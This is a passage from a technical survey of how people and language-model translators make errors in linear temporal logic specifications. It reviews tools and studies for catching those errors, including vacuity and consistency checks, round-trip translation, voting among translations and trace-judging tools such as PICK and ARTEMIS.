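Mavridou and colleagues tested the extended language on 334 requirements and concluded that it can express a wide range of them. Like the survey of patterns, this test measured coverage. An experiment like the Vienna one, with engineers randomly assigned to FRETISH or LTL, would show whether FRETISH also reduces errors.

### Teaching with plausible wrong answers

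Another approach is to correct the misconceptions themselves. Prasad and colleagues built the LTL Tutor, an online program that asks multiple-choice questions whose wrong options come from known misconceptions. One question uses the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", with the correct answer

G(on U (¬on ∧ dest))

The LTL Tutor generates wrong options by semantic mutation, which rewrites the correct formula as someone with a particular misconception would write it. People who think that x has to stop when y begins in x U y would consider "¬on" unnecessary, so the program offers G(on U dest). Removing the outer G gives an option for people who tend to leave it out. Changing symbols without regard to how people think might produce G(on U ¬on) ∧ dest, which few students would believe is correct, and choosing it would reveal little about their thinking.

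When a student chooses a wrong option, the program shows an explanation of the likely misconception and a trace that contradicts it. It also updates its estimate of which misconceptions the student has and uses that estimate to choose further questions.

The diagnosis can be wrong if the sentence is unclear. The robot formula continues to apply after arrival, so carrying the robot away later with its motor off would violate it. The option without G, on U (¬on ∧ dest), covers only the first arrival and is arguably closer to the English. A student who chooses it may understand LTL well.

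To study learning, Prasad and colleagues modelled how the chance of a correct answer changes with the number of questions a student has answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. This can detect improvement with practice, but without a comparison group it can't show that the tutor works better than ordinary exercises, or that semantic mutation works better than arbitrary wrong options. The tutor also gives students more questions on their weak points, which could hide some of their progress.

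Education research cited by Greenman and colleagues gives some reason to expect this kind of practice to help. It found that direct instruction alone is unlikely to overcome misconceptions and that learner-centred activities are much more likely to succeed, but most of it concerns other subjects. The UK class got 92% of its answers right, which shows that students can learn LTL well, but there was no controlled comparison between its teaching and that of other courses.

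### Renaming and redesigning operators

Some mistakes come from the notation. After students in round 2 used Electrum's "after" to join two events, Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for round 4. They write that their data suggest an improvement. However, round 4 had only 11 students, who still got 47% of their formulas wrong, the same share as in round 2. The new name may have prevented one kind of mistake without noticeably reducing the overall error rate.

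In a related change, Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, now inserts an implicit "and" only at line breaks, not at spaces, so formulas that use "after" to join events produce a syntax error. No experiment is needed to show that this catches the mistake, but the error message does not teach students what "after" means.

Greenman and colleagues also suggest new operators. One is a version of F ("eventually") that commits to the first suitable state, which would make the popular answer for "red is on exactly once" correct. Another is a form of "and" whose right side applies to the next state, similar to an "if … then" in the hardware language PSL. These would match what many people seem to mean, but nobody has tested whether they reduce errors. People writing specifications would also have to choose between two kinds of "eventually" and two kinds of "and", which could lead to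 new mistakes.

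## Which errors can software find without asking the author?

Software can detect a specification that contradicts itself, one that no system could meet, and one that a system satisfies for a trivial reason. It usually can't detect a sensible-looking formula that describes the wrong behaviour, because it has no access to the author's intent. When Quansah and Bonnah ran basic logical checks on their translator's output, more than 70% of the wrong formulas passed. Comparing several translations of the same sentence can catch other errors, but not a misreading that all the translations share.

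### Contradictions and formulas that are always true

The simplest check tests whether any trace satisfies the formula. A tool converts the formula to an automaton and searches for a trace that the automaton accepts. It finds none for G(blue ∧ X ¬blue), the mistaken formula for a light that alternates.

The tool runs the same search on the formula's negation to find the opposite fault, a formula that is true of every trace. Suppose an author wants red to stay on for two states in a row at some point, and writes F(r ⇒ X r) instead of F(r ∧ X r). If red is ever off, the "if" part is false in that state, which makes the formula true. If red is never off, X r is true in every state, so the formula is true in that case too.

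Quansah and Bonnah report that their filter caught 28.4% of the wrong formulas: 8.7% had invalid syntax, 12.3% were contradictory and 7.4% were always true. But they also report that 86.2% of all formulas passed and 27.8% were correct, which would mean the filter caught at most 19% of the wrong ones. On those numbers, a formula that passes has a 32% chance of being correct, compared with 28% for an unchecked one.

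The same checks helped more during training. Rewarding the translator for formulas that passed, with a penalty for those that needed repair, raised its accuracy from 18.2% to 27.8%, although the reward did not depend on whether a formula had the right meaning. Formulas that the tool had repaired were correct less often (18.4%) than those that needed no repair (29.1%).

### Requirements that conflict

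Each formula in a set can be satisfiable even when no trace satisfies them all. To check a set for consistency, a tool joins the formulas with "and" and searches for a trace as before. If no trace exists, many tools also return an unsatisfiable core, a smaller group of formulas that conflict on their own.

Andresel and colleagues tested LTLGuard's consistency check on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The translation was

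G(request ⇒ F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

and the tool correctly found that no trace satisfies it. The third requirement is essential here. Without it, the other two are consistent as long as nobody ever makes a request.

The researchers then reworded the second requirement in five ways. For "no request shall be granted" and "requests shall not be granted", the translator wrote G ¬request, which forbids the requests instead of the grants. The check again reported a conflict, but this time only between G ¬request and F request, which reveals the mistranslation. For two other wordings, one version of LTLGuard translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or". Many traces satisfy that combination, so a consistency check would miss the conflict.

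Andresel and colleagues demonstrated the check on a handful of sentences and did not measure how much it improves accuracy. The check caught the mistranslation only because another requirement happened to contradict it. A wrong formula that is consistent with the other requirements would pass undetected.

### Requirements that no system can meet

A consistent set of requirements may still be unrealizable, because the system doesn't control everything in a trace. Take these two:

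G(request ⇒ grant) ∧ G(maintenance ⇒ ¬grant)

A trace satisfies both rules if requests never arrive during maintenance. But if the environment controls when requests and maintenance occur, it can make them coincide, and then the system must both grant and refuse a request. A realizability checker looks for an environment strategy like this one. The engineers can then decide which rule takes priority, or add an assumption that requests and maintenance never coincide. The structured-English tool FRET supports this kind of analysis. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, FRET converts past-time requirements into Lustre, a language for reactive systems, and other programs then test whether the requirements are realizable.

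Checks for contradictions and unrealizable requirements mainly find formulas that are too strong. If some system can meet the author's intent, that system also meets any formula that accepts every intended trace, so a formula that is only too weak always passes both checks. The test for formulas that are always true catches only the most extreme weakness. This is a serious limitation because the most common human mistakes, such as leaving out G, tend to make formulas too weak.

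### Formulas that hold for a trivial reason

Vacuity checking can catch some of these errors. The standard example is G(request ⇒ F grant) in a system where no request ever occurs. A model checker correctly reports that the system satisfies the formula, but the result doesn't show how the system would handle a request.

A tool can test whether part of a formula affects the result by replacing that part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and running the model checker again. If the system still satisfies the formula, that part made no difference.

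| Replacement | New formula | What it means if the system still passes |
|---|---|---|
| F grant becomes false | G ¬request | Nobody ever makes a request |
| request becomes true | G F grant | Grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |

When a statement appears several times in a formula, making it true may make the formula easier to satisfy in one place and harder in another. The tool can then check whether the formula holds for every possible pattern of truth values for that statement.

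The second check is useful even when it fails. If the system satisfies the original formula but not G ¬request, the counterexample is a run that contains a request. Because the original formula holds, the run also contains a later grant, so the engineer gets an example of the system following the rule.

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM made this a practical test in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). ACTL is part of a logic that is related to LTL but describes branching possibilities instead of single traces. In their experience, typically 20% of formulas passed trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. The 20% is a rule of thumb from one company's hardware projects, and it covers only first runs, before engineers had fixed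 the obvious problems. It is not an error rate for formulas, since the fault could be in the design or the environment model. Still, it suggests that formulas that pass in early runs are worth rechecking.

Their algorithm worked only for a restricted set of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi later extended the idea to more expressive ones. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection more generally as a search for properties that could be made stronger and still hold.

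Vacuity checks can detect a missing G, the most common mistake in handwritten LTL. Suppose an author means G(r ⇒ F b), "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", but writes r ⇒ F b. This formula passes on a panel that starts with red off. Replacing F b with "false" leaves ¬r, which also passes, so the tool gives a warning. If the panel starts with red on and turns blue on later, r ⇒ F b still passes but ¬r fails, so the tool doesn't give this warning even though the G is still missing.

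Software can also expose some grounding errors. If "request" refers to a signal that is always off, the formula is satisfiable and probably realizable, but it holds vacuously in the actual system.

#### Vacuity without a system

Authors often write specifications before there is any system to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that the meaning of vacuity is less clear in that case. One option is to compare a formula with versions strengthened by replacing one of its parts. If a strengthened version is equivalent to the original, the replaced part can't matter in any system.

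This catches one of the earlier wrong answers for "red is on exactly once":

((¬r) U r) ∧ F(r ⇒ X G ¬r)

Replacing X G ¬r with "false" turns the second half into F ¬r, which accepts the same traces as the original. X G ¬r was supposed to keep red off permanently, but it has no effect, and software can detect this from the formula alone.

A requirement can also become vacuous because of the other requirements. A specification containing both G(request ⇒ F grant) and G ¬request is consistent, but the first formula holds trivially because no request ever occurs. A tool can find this by checking whether the other requirements rule out every request.

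### Changing the system to see what the formulas miss

Unlike vacuity checks, which change the formula, coverage checks usually change the system. A tool makes a small change, such as switching a light on in one state, and runs the model checker again. If every formula still passes, the specification doesn't constrain that detail.

Consider a panel that is off in state 0, red in state 1 and off from then on. Two possible changes are:

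- Red is also on in state 0.
- The single flash comes in state 3 instead of state 1.

The common wrong formula, F(r ∧ X G ¬r), accepts the panel after either change. The correct formula, (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), rejects it after the first change and accepts it after the second.

The first result shows exactly what is wrong with the popular formula. But the tool can't classify this result as an error, because a good specification also allows many variations. From the formula and the panel alone, an extra flash and a later flash look equally harmless. Coverage checks can therefore produce useful questions, but the author still has to answer them.

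The other checks produce no warning about F(r ∧ X G ¬r). The formula is neither contradictory nor always true, because a panel that flashes once satisfies it and a panel that stays dark does not. It is realizable if the system controls the light, because the system can flash it once. The replacement test for vacuity can never produce a warning either. It warns only when a working panel also satisfies the altered formula, and replacing any part of this formula with the constant that makes it harder to satisfy gives a formula that no trace satisfies.

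The vacuity test can produce a warning for the correct formula. If a panel always gives its single flash in state 0, replacing the first ¬r with "false" leaves r ∧ X G ¬r, and the panel still passes. The warning is technically right, since no state comes before the flash, but the formula and the panel are both correct. An engineer who relied only on this test would doubt the right formula more than the wrong one.

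### Translating back into English

Automated translators allow other checks because they can easily translate the same requirement many times. One check is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence.

The comparison can be crude. *VeriTrans* (2026), which translates English into propositional logic, measures how similar the words of the two texts are, and states that this does not test whether the formula and the sentence mean the same thing. For example, dropping "always" or "not" from a long requirement barely changes its vocabulary. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) instead checks whether each clause in either text has a counterpart in the other, and warns that a successful round trip is not always good evidence of a correct translation.

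In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also translate the English description back into logic, then use a solver to check whether the new formula is equivalent to the original. They tested this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They translated the rules into first-order logic rather than LTL, but the method works for any language with an equivalence check.

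Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. A smaller language model then compared each rule with its English back-translation. It classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for 24% of the rules that failed the round trip and 15% of those that passed. Agreement between the formulas is therefore only weak evidence of a faithful translation.

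One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were fully faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four had minor errors. Most of the failures were therefore false alarms about the first formula. A faithful formula can fail when the back-translation or the second formalization introduces a mistake.

The researchers also had a language model identify the faulty step and repair it, up to three times per rule. Across their four main sets of results combined, agreement rose from 57% to 83%, but the share of rules whose back-translation seemed unrelated or contradictory fell only from 19% to 18%. The second measure is noisy, but the difference suggests that repairing formulas until they agree may raise the agreement score much more than it improves the translation.

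The method can't detect an omission that persists through back-translation and retranslation, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. A translator that omits the G when formalizing "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later" writes r ⇒ F b. A faithful back-translation is "if red is on at the start, blue is on then or later", which translates to r ⇒ F b again, so the solver finds the two formulas equivalent. Comparing the English sentences could still reveal the error, but only if the reader or model detects the difference between "whenever" and "if … at the start".

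### Voting among translations

Software can also translate the sentence several times and accept the most common answer. It has to group the formulas by meaning to do this. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) gives an example with three translations: ¬(A ∧ B), ¬A ∨ ¬B, and A ∧ B. The first two are equivalent, so they form a majority even though all three are written differently.

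The August 2026 study of 15 requirements skipped this step. Its researchers compared each model's five translations of a requirement in pairs and measured the share of pairs that matched. Two formulas matched only if they were written the same way, apart from proposition names and harmless brackets. Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.67. GPT 5.2, the most accurate model, was also the least consistent, partly because it often expressed the same meaning in different ways. Low consistency by this measure is therefore a poor sign that a translation is wrong.

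Agreement is probably more informative when it comes from different models. For hardware code, *NoTB* (2026) collects designs from several independently trained model families and uses formal proof to group those that behave identically on all inputs. Engineers can then choose how many families must agree to accept a design. Requiring more families to agree leaves fewer accepted designs but gives more confidence in each.

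However, different models can make the same error. In the August 2026 study, most attempts to formalize the manual-override requirement failed, often because they reversed the same implication. The researchers did not test voting, but a vote on that requirement would probably have selected a wrong formula or produced no clear winner.

Rewording the sentence doesn't reliably make a model's wrong answers differ either. Without LTLGuard, the language model Qwen2.5-14B gave the same formula, G F delivered, for "Every message is eventually delivered" and "Every message will sooner or later be delivered". The intended formula is G(message ⇒ F delivered). The model's formula requires deliveries to continue forever, even if nobody sends another message. Its answer to a third wording was wrong in a different way, so the majority answer was wrong.

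### Comparing candidates through automata

Voting discards the minority's formulas, even though one of them may be right. NeuroSTAR, the system by Saha and colleagues for finite-trace LTL, uses the differences between candidates to improve them:

1. Four generators each write a formula. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each with a low and a high setting for randomness.
2. Software converts each formula to an automaton. It then builds one automaton for the traces that only this candidate accepts, and another for those that it rejects but some other candidate accepts.
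3. The software picks up to five short traces from each of these automata.
4. A language model judges whether each trace fits the English sentence.
5. The generators receive these judgements and all the candidate formulas, and try again. The process stops when the candidates are equivalent, or when one needs few corrections and is close enough to another.

For "red is on exactly once", suppose one candidate is F(r ∧ X G ¬r) and another is (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r). Only the first accepts the trace "red, red, off". A model that often gets the formula wrong may still easily detect that red is on twice in this trace. If all four generators write the same wrong formula, there are no differences to examine, and the process stops immediately. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because in their tests the models were much more likely to be right together than wrong together.

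The table shows the percentage of correct formulas. "Prompting alone" is the average for the same models and settings without the comparison. AdaRule is an earlier method that learns translation guidelines from examples. The strict sets leave out sentences with ambiguous timing.

| Test set | AdaRule | Prompting alone | NeuroSTAR | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 77.6 | 86.2 | 87.8 | +1.6 |
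| SynthNL | 78.9 | 76.5 | 75.8 | −0.7 |
| SpecNL | 92.9 | 87.5 | 92.9 | +5.4 |
| LangNL | 94.1 | 89.7 | 94.1 | +4.4 |
| ConfoNL, strict | 88.1 | 93.4 | 96.4 | +3.0 |
| SynthNL, strict | 81.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 | +2.6 |

On the strict sets, prompting alone accounts for most of the 8 to 18 percentage point improvement over AdaRule that the paper emphasises. The comparison through automata adds about 3 points there and changes accuracy by −0.7 to 5.4 points elsewhere. These gains are useful when accuracy is already high. However, the two largest may come from very small test sets, since the reported percentages are consistent with sets of as few as 14 and 17 sentences.

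Saha and colleagues also ran NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which have no reference formulas. It produced a formula for 107 of them. One formula was true of every trace, which a simple validity check would catch. Another reduced a section about several kinds of aggressive driving to G ¬aggressive_driving, because the list of propositions included "aggressive driving" as a single item.

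The paper presents NeuroSTAR's formula for emergency vehicles as an example of its strengths. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on, and to stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. In shortened form, the formula is

G((siren ∧ ¬officer) ⇒ F(stopped ∧ ((stopped U (¬siren ∨ officer)) ∨ G stopped)))

This formula is too weak. A driver could ignore the ambulance, keep driving for an hour and then park at the roadside. At that point "stopped" is true and the siren is long gone, so the formula is satisfied.

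To evaluate the formulas, the researchers had people look at one of the shortest traces that each formula rejects and judge whether it broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 formulas (84%). The other 17 apparently reject something that the law allows. But this test can't detect a formula whose only fault is that it is too weak, because such a formula never rejects an acceptable trace. For example, the ambulance formula correctly rejects a driver who never stops, and its weakness appears only in a trace that it accepts.

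## Can authors find errors by judging example behaviours?

Judging example traces lets authors find some errors without reading a formula, but it often fails. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) asked people who were not expected to know LTL to judge traces of a light panel. These participants reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for trained people who had written formulas for much the same sentences in earlier studies. The novices had the easier task, because the right formula was always among the candidates. Two other tools from 2026 need few judgements per formula, but their developers tested them with programs that answer every question correctly.

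### Asking about a disagreement

The method starts with several candidate formulas for the same requirement, usually from a language model. Software computes a trace that satisfies some candidates and violates others, and the author judges whether the system may behave that way. The answer rules out every candidate that conflicts with it.

Suppose an author wants red to be on in exactly one state, and the candidates are:

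- A: F(r ∧ X G ¬r)
- B: (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r)
- C: r ∧ X G ¬r
- D: G(r ⇒ X G ¬r)

B is correct. A is the common wrong answer, C requires the red state to come first, and D also accepts a panel that never shows red. Judging three example behaviours is enough to rule out A, C and D.

| Trace | Accepted by | Author's answer | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red, then off forever | A | Reject | A |
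| Off, red, then off forever | A, B, D | Accept | C |
| Off forever | D | Reject | D |

To separate A from B, the software searches for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B or B ∧ ¬A. Only A ∧ ¬B can be satisfied, because A accepts every trace that B accepts. If neither could be satisfied, the two formulas would be equivalent and the software could drop one without asking the author. The automatic checks don't flag A, but here the author only has to notice that red is on twice.

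*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) applies this method in LTLTalk, a tool for giving tasks to robots. The user describes a task in English and provides one example trace. LTLTalk generates candidates, picks the two it rates most likely, and has the user judge a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. Gavran and colleagues report that users need to answer only a few questions. But each answer may rule out only one candidate, so narrowing n candidates to one can take up to n − 1 answers.

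### Correcting a translation piece by piece

Two later tools have users check parts of the formula instead of traces. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a language model lists the formula fragment it chose for each phrase. The user can edit, add or delete fragments, and the model then writes a new formula. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold all the time. Changing the fragment for "b holds as well" to "⇒ b" led the model to the intended formula, G(a ⇒ b).

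Five experts wrote the 36 test sentences to be hard for automated translators. Editing fragments raised the number of correct translations from 16 to 31 with OpenAI's Codex, and from 12 to 21 with GPT-3.5. However, Cosler and colleagues say they made these repairs themselves, and they had the experts' formulas to aim for. The result shows that a few edits are often enough to reach a known formula, but not that users would notice which fragment is wrong. Users also need to know enough LTL to correct it.

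One of the repairs was unnecessary. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a and the tool produced a U (b ∨ G a). The researchers treated this as an ambiguity and added brackets to a fragment, but the two formulas are equivalent, because if a holds up to some state and forever from then on, it holds forever. A software search for a distinguishing trace would have found none, so the user would have had nothing to judge.

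Correct fragments can also add up to a wrong formula. In the paper's opening example, two grants must not coincide "until it is allowed", and the translation is

G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a)

The paper calls this correct, and the fragment ¬(g0 ∧ g1) is. But G applies the "until" at every state, so the formula requires permission to be given infinitely often, while the sentence doesn't require it to be given even once.

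SynthTL, which Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) describe in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, splits the English into a tree of smaller and smaller phrases. The user checks each fragment and each split. Software then substitutes the fragments into one another by fixed rules, without using the language model.

The researchers used SynthTL to formalize three modules of a widely used hardware protocol, with English descriptions of 268 to 643 words. The user had to inspect 81 to 117 items per module, and the average fragment was 2.4% as long as the full formula. On average, the user had to supply more than a third of the fragments in the final tree because none of the model's suggestions for them was right. The version of nl2spec in the comparison started with correct fragments, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, never combined them into a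 correct formula.

The "user" in this experiment was what the paper calls an oracle, which always chose or supplied a correct fragment. The experiment therefore measured the amount of checking required but not how accurately people do it. Since people often misjudge formulas they read, a real user might approve some wrong fragments.

### What novices achieved with PICK

PICK, the tool by Prasad and colleagues, goes back to showing traces, two at a time. It treats each judgement as a vote on all the candidates:

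- If the user accepts a trace, candidates that accept it get an upvote and candidates that reject it get a downvote.
- If the user rejects a trace, candidates that accept it get a downvote. Candidates that reject it get nothing, so a formula can't win just because the user disliked the others.
- If the user is unsure, no votes change.

Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The last remaining candidate wins if it has at least one upvote, although the version in the studies required four. In early trials with text patterns, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many people ended up with none left. Raising the limit to two reduced the share of such outcomes by 27% on average.

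This tolerance for slips requires extra questions. In the example above, rejecting "red, red, then off forever" gives A only one downvote. To eliminate A, the user has to reject another trace that A accepts, such as "red, off, red, then off forever".

For the LTL study, the researchers recruited online workers who had programming experience and were familiar with "and", "or" and "not". The study used three sentences: red is on in exactly one state; red is on for zero or more states and then off for good; and whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. The candidates, which the workers never saw, were formulas that people trained in LTL had written in the two studies by Greenman and colleagues. There were nine for the first sentence, seven for the second and three for the third.

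| Group | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Novices using PICK | Judge traces | 84 of 150 (56.0%) |
| Participants in the 2022 study | Write a formula | 104 of 240 (43.3%) |
| Participants in the follow-up | Write a formula | 59 of 134 (44.0%) |

The groups differed significantly only on the "exactly one state" sentence, where the novices' odds of success were about six times those of the trained groups. That sentence also had the popular wrong answer, whose error is much easier to see in a trace than in the formula.

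The novices probably did worse than one of the trained groups on the sentence about red and blue. The difference was close to significant (p = 0.07), and a separate test could not establish that the novices were at most ten percentage points behind, which it would have done if they had been ahead. The novices' overall lead therefore depends heavily on one sentence.

The tasks also differ too much for the totals to show that judging traces beats writing formulas. Someone who picked candidates at random would be right about 20% of the time, whereas a random formula would almost never be right. To separate the effect of the traces from that of having a list of candidates, the study would have needed novices who chose from the formulas directly, or trained people who used PICK.

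PICK's other experiments did include such a comparison. For regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, one group of people chose from a list and two other groups judged example strings, each using a different version of PICK. On a problem about words made of a's and b's, 22% of the people who chose from the list were right, compared with 60% and 72% of those who used PICK. The advantage was significant for both versions on two of the four problems, and for one version on a third. In the experiment on access-control policies, it was significant for both versions on one of three problems. Whether PICK also displayed the candidates made no significant difference. These results are better evidence that judging examples helps, although they do not cover LTL.

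In the LTL study, 66 of the 150 attempts ended with the wrong formula or no formula. Ending with no formula is less dangerous, because the user knows that something is wrong. In the access-control experiment, people using PICK were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate as people who chose from a list. Those who chose from a list more often settled on a wrong policy.

The wording of the English sentences may have caused some of the failures. The second sentence says that red "turns off", but the correct formula also accepts a panel on which red never comes on. Someone who thinks a light can turn off only if it was on will reject that panel, and therefore the correct formula. The participants were also judging traces against another person's sentence, so an author who knows what they want might do better.

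### How many traces does an author have to judge?

The people who found the right formula with PICK judged a median of 14 traces for the "exactly one state" sentence, 16 for the sentence with seven candidates, and 8 for the one with three. That many may be acceptable for one important requirement, but it's a lot for a specification with a hundred requirements. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza and colleagues present ARTEMIS, a tool designed to reduce the number of traces and their complexity.

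ARTEMIS first uses a language model to split a requirement into parts and write several versions of each part in structured English, such as FRETISH. One aircraft requirement says that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. The model gives two versions of the trigger ("upon limit" and "whenever limit") and nine of the response, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually". The user confirms that the split has not lost or added anything, then answers questions about traces for one part at a time.

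A trace for one part makes sense because ARTEMIS finds a situation in which the rest of the requirement drops out. One full candidate, slightly simplified, is

G((¬fail ∧ limit) ⇒ X pullup)

If nothing ever fails and the limit is exceeded only in the first state, this formula is true exactly when X pullup is true. The user can therefore judge the timing of the response from traces that show only whether the pull-up is active.

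#### Who answered the questions?

The paper's two main results measure different things. The first measures the accuracy of the language model's translations before any user has judged a trace. ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as accurate with GPT-4.1. A requirement counted as a success if at least one of ten translations was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. This test may favour ARTEMIS, since every requirement in it had a plausible formula that the structured English could express.

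In the other result, ARTEMIS reduced validation effort, measured by the number of traces judged, by up to 10.83 times compared with LTLTalk's method. A program, not a person, accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so the judgements had none of the misreadings or inconsistencies that a person's might.

The maximum of 10.83 is also far from typical, since ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average, or 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. The benefit is clearest in the worst cases. No requirement took more than 11 traces with ARTEMIS, while one took 93 with LTLTalk's method. The counts leave out the work of checking how ARTEMIS split the requirement. Mendoza and colleagues consider this work negligible, but it may not be, because the user has to notice missing information, which readers of specifications often overlook.

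#### Does each answer halve the candidates?

The paper states that ARTEMIS reduces the worst-case number of traces for n candidates from about n to about log n. It does this by looking for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates accept, so that either answer rules out about half of them.

For example, 16 candidate specifications might require red to come on within the first k states, with a different k from 1 to 16 for each. A trace on which red first comes on in the ninth state satisfies the eight candidates with k of at least 9. Whether the author accepts or rejects this trace, eight candidates remain. If each later trace also splits the remaining candidates in half, four answers are enough to find the right one.

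Now suppose the 16 candidates are "red is on in state k and at no other time", for k from 0 to 15. No trace satisfies more than one of them, so each trace the author rejects rules out at most one candidate. Finding the right one can therefore take 15 answers, however the traces are chosen.

The four candidates for "exactly one state" have the same problem. Every possible trace satisfies all four, exactly three (A, B and D), only A, only D, or none. Because no trace satisfies exactly two, the author may need to give three answers instead of two.

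Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that mutually exclusive candidates are eliminated one at a time. They argue that the logarithmic figure holds for all but a vanishing fraction of possible candidate sets, because most ways of dividing a large set are close to even. But real candidates are different readings of one sentence, which often imply or exclude one another, so they aren't a random selection from all possible sets. The experiment is better evidence. Some requirements had hundreds of different candidates, and the number of traces grew roughly with the logarithm of that number. This suggests that ARTEMIS usually needs few traces, but doesn't guarantee it in the worst case.

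Halving also makes mistakes more harmful. ARTEMIS discards a candidate after one conflicting answer, so a single mistake can remove the right formula. If each answer is correct with probability 95% and errors are independent, the right formula survives four answers 81% of the time and 11 answers 57% of the time. PICK tolerates one mistake because it discards a candidate only after two downvotes, but that rule is partly why it needs more answers.

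### Searching every short formula

A language model may not produce the right candidate. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) avoids relying on a model by considering every LTLf formula up to a certain size. The program starts with ten labelled traces, discards the formulas that conflict with them, and takes the shortest remaining formula as its hypothesis. It then repeatedly looks for a trace that separates the hypothesis from a rival, and the label given to that trace eliminates one of the two.

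If the intended formula is within the size limit and all answers are correct, this process provably finds an equivalent formula. In tests with 36 target formulas, it succeeded in all 180 runs. Including the starting traces, it needed an average of 16.2 traces when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 when it used only traces that could occur in a particular environment. The largest searches covered 5.1 million formulas and took about ten seconds.

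The targets were small, with at most seven operators and propositions (counting ¬r as one). The correct formula for "red is on in exactly one state" is that long. The program also needed the target's size to within one, and a single search with a size limit of nine took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The number of formulas grows so quickly with size that the method can't simply be extended to long requirements.

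As with ARTEMIS, a program answered all the questions. Roy and Huang leave for future work both a study with human users and answers that may be wrong. Their tool can also ask for hints in plain English, such as whether something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of traces by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm when the tool used them only to decide which rivals to try first, but the success rate fell to between 54% and 74% when it used them to narrow the search.

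The experiments also show that finding errors depends on which traces an author sees. One version of the program compared its hypothesis with only three alternatives at a time, and it often stopped too early and returned a wrong formula. When the researchers checked the 135 wrong formulas against random traces from the environment, 60 traces exposed only 3 of them and 300 exposed 21. An author who watches ordinary simulations could easily see only acceptable behaviour even when the formula is wrong.

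### What examples cannot settle

A finite number of traces is always enough to tell apart a finite list of candidates, but not always enough if the intended formula could be any LTL formula. Suppose an author means F r, "red comes on at some point", and labels any finite number of traces. Each accepted trace has a state at which red first comes on. If the latest of these is state 40, then "red comes on by state 40" fits all the answers too, since it also rejects every trace without red. Adding a trace on which red first comes on at state 41 rules out that formula, but not "red comes on by state 41".

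ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, determined which parts of the logic avoid this problem. For finite traces, they classified every combination of the operators they considered and found few in which finitely many examples can always identify a formula. No combination that includes U works, and neither does any that has a temporal operator together with "and", "or" and "not". Infinite traces help in some cases, but even formulas built from only F and "and" still cause trouble.

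One remedy is to show patterns instead of single traces. The pattern "any number of states without red, then red" stands for infinitely many examples, so an author who accepts it rules out every deadline for red at once. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that a few such patterns can identify any formula built from "and", "or" and "eventually, after the current state" on finite traces. They believe, but have not proved, that patterns can't do this for the whole logic.

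Another remedy is to rank the formulas, so that a program tries them in order and returns the first that fits the examples. The examples then only have to rule out the formulas earlier in the order, which makes every LTL formula on finite traces learnable. But the program may return F r because it is shorter than the version with a deadline, even if the author has not ruled out the deadline.

### When correct answers lead to the wrong formula

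The intended formula is sometimes missing from the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no plausible formula for 14% of ARTEMIS's test requirements, even after up to 1,000 attempts each. To count the traces, the researchers added experts' formulas, which real users would not have, to the candidates. A newer model would probably fail less often, but its users still couldn't know in advance when it had failed.

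When no candidate is correct, PICK can reveal this by eliminating them all. In the regular-expression study, one problem, about valid dates, had no correct candidate. Of the people who chose from a list, 26% noticed, compared with 66% and 70% of those who used the two versions of PICK. Some of that success may be accidental, because PICK users also sometimes reject every candidate when one is right.

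If all the candidates share an error, however, comparing them may not reveal it. Suppose the author means G(r ⇒ F b) and the candidates are r ⇒ F b and r ⇒ X F b, both missing the G. They disagree only on traces that begin with red on. The author correctly accepts "red and blue together, then nothing", so the software selects r ⇒ F b. It doesn't have to ask about a panel that turns red later.

PICK partly protects against this. If the last candidate has too few upvotes, PICK keeps asking about traces that the candidate accepts or rejects, and one of these might show red coming on later without blue. Candidates based on known misconceptions would make such a question more likely, and the 2026 slides by Prasad and colleagues include a "semantic mutator" in PICK for this purpose.

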